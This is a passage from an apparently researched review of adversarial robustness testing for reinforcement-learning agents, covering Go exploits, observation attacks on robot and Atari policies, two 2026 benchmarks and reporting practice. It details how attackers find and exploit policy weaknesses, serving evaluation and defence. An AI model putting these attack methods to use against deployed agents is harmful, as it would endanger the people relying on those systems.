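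Go may also be easier to defend than many real tasks, because it has fixed rules and a limited set of legal moves, and playing safely against an attacker does not conflict with playing well. Tseng and colleagues argue that failure in Go is a bad sign for more open-ended settings. But Go has an enormous number of possible positions, and an attacker gets over a hundred moves to set up a trap, so a simpler task might give an attacker fewer chances.

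In August 2026, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving the programs nine stones. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke explained that researchers first found the trick by setting very weak programs against strong ones. His account sounds like the 2023 attack, but it is not a test of any particular new network.

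### Training against more attacks, or more opponents

Tseng and colleagues suggest reducing the computation needed to find attacks, so that a defender can train on many more of them. One proposal, latent adversarial training, changes the numbers inside the network directly instead of searching for moves that would produce the change, which avoids playing out each attack. But some of these internal changes may not correspond to any legal position, so training on them could be wasted effort.

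Another proposal is to train against a population of opponents. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the procedure behind GRAD, does this. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar used a league in which some members were trained mainly to find weaknesses in the others. Such opponents might discover something like the cyclic attack during training, whereas a copy of the agent is unlikely to try it.

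A comparison in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on the fighting game Street Fighter. The agent trained in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all of the agents trained with two-player methods, such as a league or PSRO. But a new opponent trained with PPO eventually won more than half of its fights against each of them. Human players could also beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using well-timed low kicks. The researchers concluded that none of the methods came close to an equilibrium. A win rate just above 50% would not prove that by itself, but the success of such simple tactics makes it plausible.

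Using a population of opponents takes more care in cooperative games, because an opponent rewarded for lowering a shared score can refuse to do its part, which reveals no weakness in its partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) introduces a training method that prevents this self-sabotage. In tests that included the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with the method coped better with unfamiliar partners. The method also found genuine failures in existing agents trained by others.

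### Aiming for an equilibrium, or adapting in use

Some algorithms are designed to approach an equilibrium directly. Counterfactual regret minimisation tracks how much better each alternative action would have done and shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the resulting strategies approaches an equilibrium, and programs based on this method have beaten professional poker players. *DiffFP* (2025) describes applying the method to games with continuous actions and high-dimensional states as still an open problem, and instead uses fictitious play, in which each player learns to respond to its opponent's average past behaviour.

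Go has discrete actions, but it is far too large for the exact version of regret minimisation. DeepNash, a related equilibrium-seeking program, learned to play the board game Stratego, whose game tree is about 10¹⁷⁵ times as large as that of Go, which suggests that size alone does not rule out the approach. Playing Stratego well does not show that DeepNash is hard to exploit, since KataGo also played Go well but lost to opponents trained to beat it. DeepNash would need to be tested against opponents trained in the same way.

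All of these agents stop learning once training ends. Tseng and colleagues also propose defences that keep updating the agent while attackers are looking for a weakness. If an attacker needs thousands of games to develop its strategy, the weakness might be gone by the time it finishes. These defences would not stop somebody who had prepared the attack on a private copy of the agent, at least for the first few games. Continued updating also conflicts with normal practice for safety-critical systems. As Gleave and colleagues point out, developers usually test such a system and then freeze it, because further learning could introduce faults that nobody has tested for.

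## How attack-based tests are run, and how much they miss

In the Go experiments, some defenders looked robust only because nobody had trained a good enough attacker. Tests of robot and Atari policies can overstate robustness for the same reason. A careful test has five steps.

1. Fix the policy and the perturbation limit, including the units in which the limit applies.
2. Choose several families of attack that search in different ways. For robots, these are usually RS, which follows a critic, and the learned attackers SA-RL and PA-AD.
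3. Train attackers from each family against this particular policy, with many different settings and random seeds.
4. Run many episodes against each attacker and average the returns.
5. Rerun the most harmful attacker on fresh episodes, and report that average next to the nominal return.

The number of episodes matters because the lowest of many noisy averages is too low. Suppose 2,328 attackers are all equally harmful and the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1,000. The lowest average would be about 490 points too low by chance with 50 episodes per attacker, and about 110 points too low with 1,000.

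Apart from this sampling error, adding attackers can only lower the reported minimum. But a long run of attackers that fail to lower it is weak evidence that the search is near the worst case. If a tester draws the attackers' settings at random from a fixed range, the chance that attacker k does more damage than all the previous ones is 1/k, whatever the policy. After 216 such attackers, there is a 68% chance that none of the next 100 will lower the minimum.

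### 2,328 attackers per policy

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published a much larger test than earlier ones. They compared eight training methods on three robots and trained 2,328 attackers for each of the 24 policies. By their count, earlier tests had used 30, 50 or 216 attackers.

| Attack | Combinations of settings | Attackers (three seeds each) | CPU-hours per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
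| RS | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
| Total | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

The settings include learning rates and how much randomness the attacker uses while it learns. Each SA-RL and PA-AD attacker trained for 2 million steps, the same number as the policy it attacked. The whole evaluation took about 33,000 CPU-hours.

The next table shows some of the results. "SA" is the state-adversarial penalty and "WocaR" is the worst-case value term without that penalty. RaC-SA and RaC-Mono are two of the constrained methods that Andam and colleagues proposed.

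| Robot | Training | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | WocaR | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| HalfCheetah | WocaR + SA | 4,786 | 4,397 | 4,469 | 4,458 |
| HalfCheetah | SA | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| Hopper | WocaR + SA | 3,147 | 1,151 | 1,280 | 1,218 |
| Walker2d | WocaR + SA | 4,800 | 4,444 | 4,470 | 4,466 |
| Walker2d | SA | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
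| Walker2d | RaC-SA | 5,763 | 4,858 | 3,866 | 4,339 |
| Walker2d | RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |

WocaR was the only method to lose all of its return on HalfCheetah, falling from 5,666 to −89. SA kept 77% of its return on HalfCheetah but fell from 6,129 to 401 on Walker2d, so the same method's robustness can vary widely between robots.

Andam and colleagues report these figures as interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. An interquartile mean is less sensitive to a few unusual episodes than an ordinary average, but it can differ a lot from the expected return. For example, the SA result of 401 on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 2,097. A policy that earned 400 in 80% of episodes and 5,600 in the rest would produce almost exactly both figures, but its average return would be 1,440.

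The error can also make a policy look better than it is. RaC-Radial, one of the constrained methods, scored 4,849 on Walker2d under RS, with a standard deviation of 2,002. If it had earned 4,850 in 80% of episodes and nothing in the rest, the interquartile mean and standard deviation would again be about the same, but the average would be only 3,880. An interquartile mean is therefore not a valid upper bound on the worst-case return, which is an expectation over all episodes. The −89 for WocaR is less doubtful because its standard deviation is only 162.

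Andam and colleagues also chose which policies to report partly by their performance under attack. From each method's training runs, they took the policies with good nominal returns, discarded those that did badly against 40 RS attackers, ran the full test on the rest and reported the best. This favours policies whose weaknesses the attackers happened to miss. The same applies to the three values they tried for the tolerated loss in RaC-SA and RaC-Radial (10%, 20% and 50%). In all six combinations of method and robot, the RS result in the main table matches the result for the value that did best under RS. They could have removed this bias by training new attackers against each chosen policy and reporting only those results.

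They also do not report how the lowest return changed as they added attackers, so we do not know how much the extra computation helped. A random 216 of their attackers would have had only a 9% chance of including the strongest, but the second or tenth strongest may have been almost as harmful.

### The published WocaR scores

WocaR's collapse seems to contradict the paper that introduced the method. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reported HalfCheetah returns of 6,032 without an attack, 5,319 under RS, 5,365 under SA-RL and 4,269 under PA-AD. The tests used 30 critics for RS and 100 attackers each for SA-RL and PA-AD.

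Most of the difference probably comes from the policies. The published WocaR method includes a penalty like SA's, with extra weight on states where a wrong action would be costly. It also gives the policy an LSTM memory, whereas Andam and colleagues used a small network without memory. Their "WocaR + SA" policy is therefore the closer match, although it also lacks the memory:

| Robot | Published WocaR, lowest return | WocaR + SA, lowest return |
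|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 4,397 |
| Hopper | 2,390 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 4,444 |

Despite facing about ten times as many attackers, the newer policy did slightly better on HalfCheetah and much better on Walker2d. It did worse only on Hopper. But these are different policies, and they were chosen differently. Liang and colleagues trained 30 per method and reported one with middling performance, while Andam and colleagues reported the best. The comparison therefore cannot show how much damage the original 230 attackers missed. Measuring that would require running the larger set of attackers on the original policies.

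Results on the penalty also conflict. Liang and colleagues found that WocaR still outperformed the ATLA methods on Hopper after they removed the penalty, but the Hopper policy of Andam and colleagues fell from 3,317 to 596 without it. The missing memory, the stronger attackers or the training settings could each explain the difference.

### Leaving out a family of attacks

On Walker2d, RaC-Mono's lowest return is 2,667 under the RS and SA-RL attack families, but 1,603 once PA-AD is included. A tester who trained 1,032 attackers but left out PA-AD would have overestimated the policy's worst-case return by more than 1,000 points.

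But PA-AD was rarely the strongest family. Across the 24 policies, RS gave the lowest return 13 times, SA-RL 8 times and PA-AD 3 times, although many of the differences are too small to matter. This is surprising, because RS is the oldest of the three and takes the least compute, and Liang and colleagues had described PA-AD as the strongest existing attack. The initial screening against RS should also have removed policies especially vulnerable to it. Perhaps earlier studies tuned RS too little, since 30 critics cannot cover many settings. Another possible reason is that none of the 24 policies had trained against an attacker.

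Atari policies also need to be tested with a variety of attacks. Liang and colleagues attacked several Atari policies with ε = 3/255, three times the limit that Zhang and colleagues used in 2020. The one-step attack in the table, MinBest, uses FGSM to make the policy's preferred action less likely.

| Game | Policy | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | MinBest, 1 step | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ordinary DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −9.7 | −19.0 |
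| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
| Pong | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| BankHeist | Ordinary DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |

PGD was the most harmful attack on the ordinary policies and the least harmful on the hardened ones. A tester who chose the attack that did the most damage to an undefended policy would therefore have picked the weakest one for testing a hardened policy.

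### Benchmarks with many configurations

Two benchmarks from 2026 aim to make tests easier to repeat and compare. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested agents on a lunar landing task and a motorway driving task. It reports results for 192 configurations, combining six agents, four attack settings and eight defence settings. The attack settings are no attack, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, a gradient attack that changes only the few input values with the most influence on the policy. None of these attacks plans ahead or learns from earlier episodes, so the benchmark does not search hard for any one agent's weaknesses.

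Its defences process the observation before the policy receives it, for example by averaging the last three observations. The library gives an attack access to the policy but not to the defence, so the attack apparently computes its changes without accounting for the defence. Averaging raised one lander's score under PGD from 59% of normal to 75%. An attacker who knew about the averaging could repeat the same error for several steps, and averaging would not remove it.

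Mohan and colleagues score each configuration by the area under the curve of return against ε, from ε = 0 to 0.05. This summarises several attack sizes in one number but can hide a collapse in return. An agent that performs normally up to ε = 0.025 and earns nothing at 0.05 would still score 0.75 out of 1.

Even without stronger attacks, the benchmark gives good evidence that some defences are harmful in themselves. A defence that clips unusual values turned the DQN lander's score negative, while the attacks alone left it at 79% or more.

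The other benchmark covers agents with world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change and practise on those predictions. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four such agents on 20 tasks with images as input, using five attack objectives, each with one gradient step and with ten. The table shows how often each objective did the most damage across the 80 agent-task pairs.

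| What the attack tries to do | Pairs in which it was strongest |
|---|---|
| Lower the critic's estimate of the state's value | 32 |
| Make the choice of action more random | 28 |
| Change the distribution of actions | 12 |
| Shift the agent's internal summary of the state | 4 |
| Make that summary conflict with the agent's own prediction | 4 |

The MAD attack from 2020 aims to change the policy's distribution of actions. A test that used only this objective would have missed the strongest of the five objectives in 85% of cases. Even the most successful objective was not the strongest in 60% of cases.

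The benchmark's overall ranking makes agents look more robust than they are, because it averages the five attacks with random noise. The agent ranked most robust, R2-Dreamer, averages 0.61 on the robot-arm tasks, on a scale where 1 means complete success at every attack size. Without the random noise, its average is 0.56, and under the most harmful objective it is 0.47.

Unlike RoAd-RL, ARB4WM also lets the attacker take the defence into account. It measures how much of the lost return a defence restores:

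recovery = (return with defence − return under attack) / (normal return − return under attack)

If an agent normally scores 900, drops to 300 under attack and scores 600 with the defence, the recovery is 0.5, because the defence restores half of the lost score. Compressing the image and replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours worked best when the attacker ignored the defence, but the benefit shrank when the attacker took the defence into account when computing its changes. Adding random noise lost less of its benefit, but only because it had restored little return to begin with.

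### A test close to the training attacks

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) is an example of a test whose attacks resemble those used in training. Four simulated robots share a policy and have to reach their goals on an 8 by 8 grid. Ahmed trained the policy with FGSM and PGD attacks computed on an older, frozen policy, then kept the version that did best against FGSM and PGD attacks computed on the policy itself.

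The final test used ten FGSM and PGD settings and eleven kinds of random sensor fault. In the worst setting, an ordinary policy's success rate fell from 95.8% to 2.5%, while the best hardened policy's fell from 95.0% to 77.5%. This is a large improvement against the chosen attacks, but the test included no learned attacker, which might find a way to delay one robot slightly and so block the other three later.

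Ahmed also repeated PGD from five random starting points and took the lowest success rate, which reduced the scores by a further 3 to 8 points. Ahmed acknowledges that these results are not a true worst case, because stronger attacks could lower them.

### Why searches fail

The gradient may point in an unhelpful direction or be zero. Suppose a defence rounds each input to one of 16 levels. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, even though a slightly larger change would push the input to the next level. Attackers can get around this by ignoring the rounding when they compute the gradient and including the rounding when they test the result.

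Steps that are too small can also weaken a search. RoAd-RL and ARB4WM both use ten PGD steps of ε/10. Starting from the true observation, an input value reaches the limit of ε only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. If one step goes the other way, it ends at 0.8ε. Ahmed used steps of 2ε/10, which leave room to correct a step in the wrong direction.

Learned attackers have a different problem, because they can settle too early on a mediocre strategy. SA-RL explores by adding random noise to its own output, which mostly produces small variations on what it already does. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, instead gave the attacker a bonus for exploring:

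attacker's objective = −(victim's success) + τ × (exploration bonus)

The attack was tested with four bonuses. The first rewards the attacker for leading the victim into as many different states as possible, and the second for reaching states that earlier versions of the attacker had not reached. The third rewards it for drawing the victim towards a chosen bad state, and the fourth for behaving differently from its own past versions. The bonus's weight, τ, starts at 1 and can shrink automatically when the attack becomes less harmful, so that exploring does not replace the goal of harming the victim.

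These attackers reduced the returns of WocaR policies by 34% to 54% across four robots. The WocaR walker had learned to keep its body low. SA-RL could neither knock it over nor slow it down, but one of the new attackers made it lean forward until it fell. Zheng and colleagues also found that a policy could resist one of the four versions and fail against another. Part of SA-RL's disadvantage may come from the comparison's setup, which gave it only a simple signal of the victim's success instead of the detailed reward it normally uses.

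An attack may also have the wrong objective, as in the two-step example, and running it for more steps does not correct that. In BankHeist, Liang and colleagues increased PGD from 10 steps to 50 without further reducing the hardened policies' returns. PA-AD, which plans ahead, reduced SA-DQN's return to less than half its return under PGD.

Attack timing matters especially when the policy has a memory. On four ARB4WM tasks, attacking only the first half of an episode reduced one agent's average score under the five objectives to 0.64, compared with 0.76 for only the second half. The early errors probably stayed in the agent's memory after the attack stopped. An objective that measures only the immediate change in the action does not account for this lasting effect.

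Finally, some failures are so rare that a learning attacker never encounters one. An attacker that trains for 2 million steps sees about 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The simulated humanoid that Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested in 2018 fell about once in 110,000 random episodes. At that rate, 2,000 random episodes would have less than a 2% chance of containing a fall, so an attacker that starts by acting randomly and is rewarded only for a fall would probably have nothing to learn from.

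Uesato et al. and the Go researchers both overcame this by starting with weaker, earlier versions of the policy under attack. For other policies, a tester could save several versions during training, attack the weakest first and continue training the same attacker against each later one. This works only if the versions share weaknesses, and adversarial training may have removed the early versions' weaknesses and left the final policy with new ones.

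### Signs of a weak test

Certain results would be impossible with a perfect attacker, apart from sampling error. They prove that the search has missed something even when nobody knows the true worst case:

- *One gradient step does more damage than many.* The single step's result was also available to the longer search. In RoAd-RL, the DQN lander kept 79% of its score under FGSM but 85% under PGD. The small PGD steps may be the reason.
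- *A larger limit does less damage.* The temporally coupled attackers failed this check.
- *Random changes do more damage than optimised ones.* ARB4WM passes this check easily. R2-Dreamer scored 0.87 under random noise on the robot-arm tasks and between 0.47 and 0.65 under the attacks.
- *The attack raises the return.* An attacker can always show the true observation and do no harm. In RoAd-RL, the PPO lander scored up to 47% above normal under attack. Mohan and colleagues warn that this is not robustness, because the agent was poor to begin with and the changes sometimes helped it by accident.
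- *An attack built for another policy does more damage than one built for this policy.* The last attacker in the nine-round Go experiment beat some earlier defenders that their own attackers could not.

Some results are possible but still suspicious. The PPO driver in RoAd-RL scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence. It may take the same action whatever it observes, in which case its robustness is real but worthless. According to the introduction of Ahmed's paper, one FGSM step with ε = 0.20 reduces the ordinary policy's success rate to 2.5%, but PGD with the same ε and five starting points leaves it at 72.5%. Either PGD failed badly, which would cast doubt on the hardened policies' scores too, or the 2.5% comes from one of the other 20 settings.

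Many of these checks come from research on image classifiers, including the PGD restarts of Mądry and colleagues in 2017 and the gradient-free search of Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues in 2018. One useful check on classifiers is to let the attacker change a picture without limit. The attacker can then replace the picture with one of a different object, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it stays high, the attack is broken. This check is harder to apply to policies, because the lowest return an unlimited attacker can force depends on the task. In the three-state example, the coin-toss policy earned 50 even when the attacker could show it any state.

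A test can pass all these checks and still miss the worst case if its attackers have the wrong objective, as in the two-step example. The problem might then show up only under a different family of attack.

### What to report

To interpret a return measured under attack, a reader needs to know the exact limit on changes to the observations, including the norm, the value of ε, whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole episode, and how the observations were scaled. RoAd-RL, for example, caps the change to each number separately for agents with discrete actions and uses a Euclidean limit for those with continuous actions, so the same ε allows different changes for the two kinds of agent.

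The report should also describe the attacked policy, including any memory, added noise or processing of the observation, and explain how the researchers chose it. If they used attacks to choose it, they should train new attackers for the final result. If the training run they report is not typical, they should also give the results of the other runs.

The report should list the attacker families, the number of attackers in each, their range of settings, their training time and whether they had access to the policy's weights and defences. The policy's lowest return against each family is more informative than an average across all families. A graph of how the lowest return changes with the number of attackers would help readers judge whether more of the same search is likely to lower it much further.

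The main figure should be the ordinary average return under the most harmful attacker, measured on fresh episodes and reported with its sampling error and the nominal return. Researchers can add an interquartile mean, but it should not replace the average. They should present the average as an upper limit, writing "the worst-case return is at most about 1,600" rather than "the policy keeps a return of 1,600 under attack".

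Publishing the trained policy is as important as reporting any of these figures, because other researchers can then lower the limit, as Sun and colleagues apparently did with the SA-PPO and ATLA policies.
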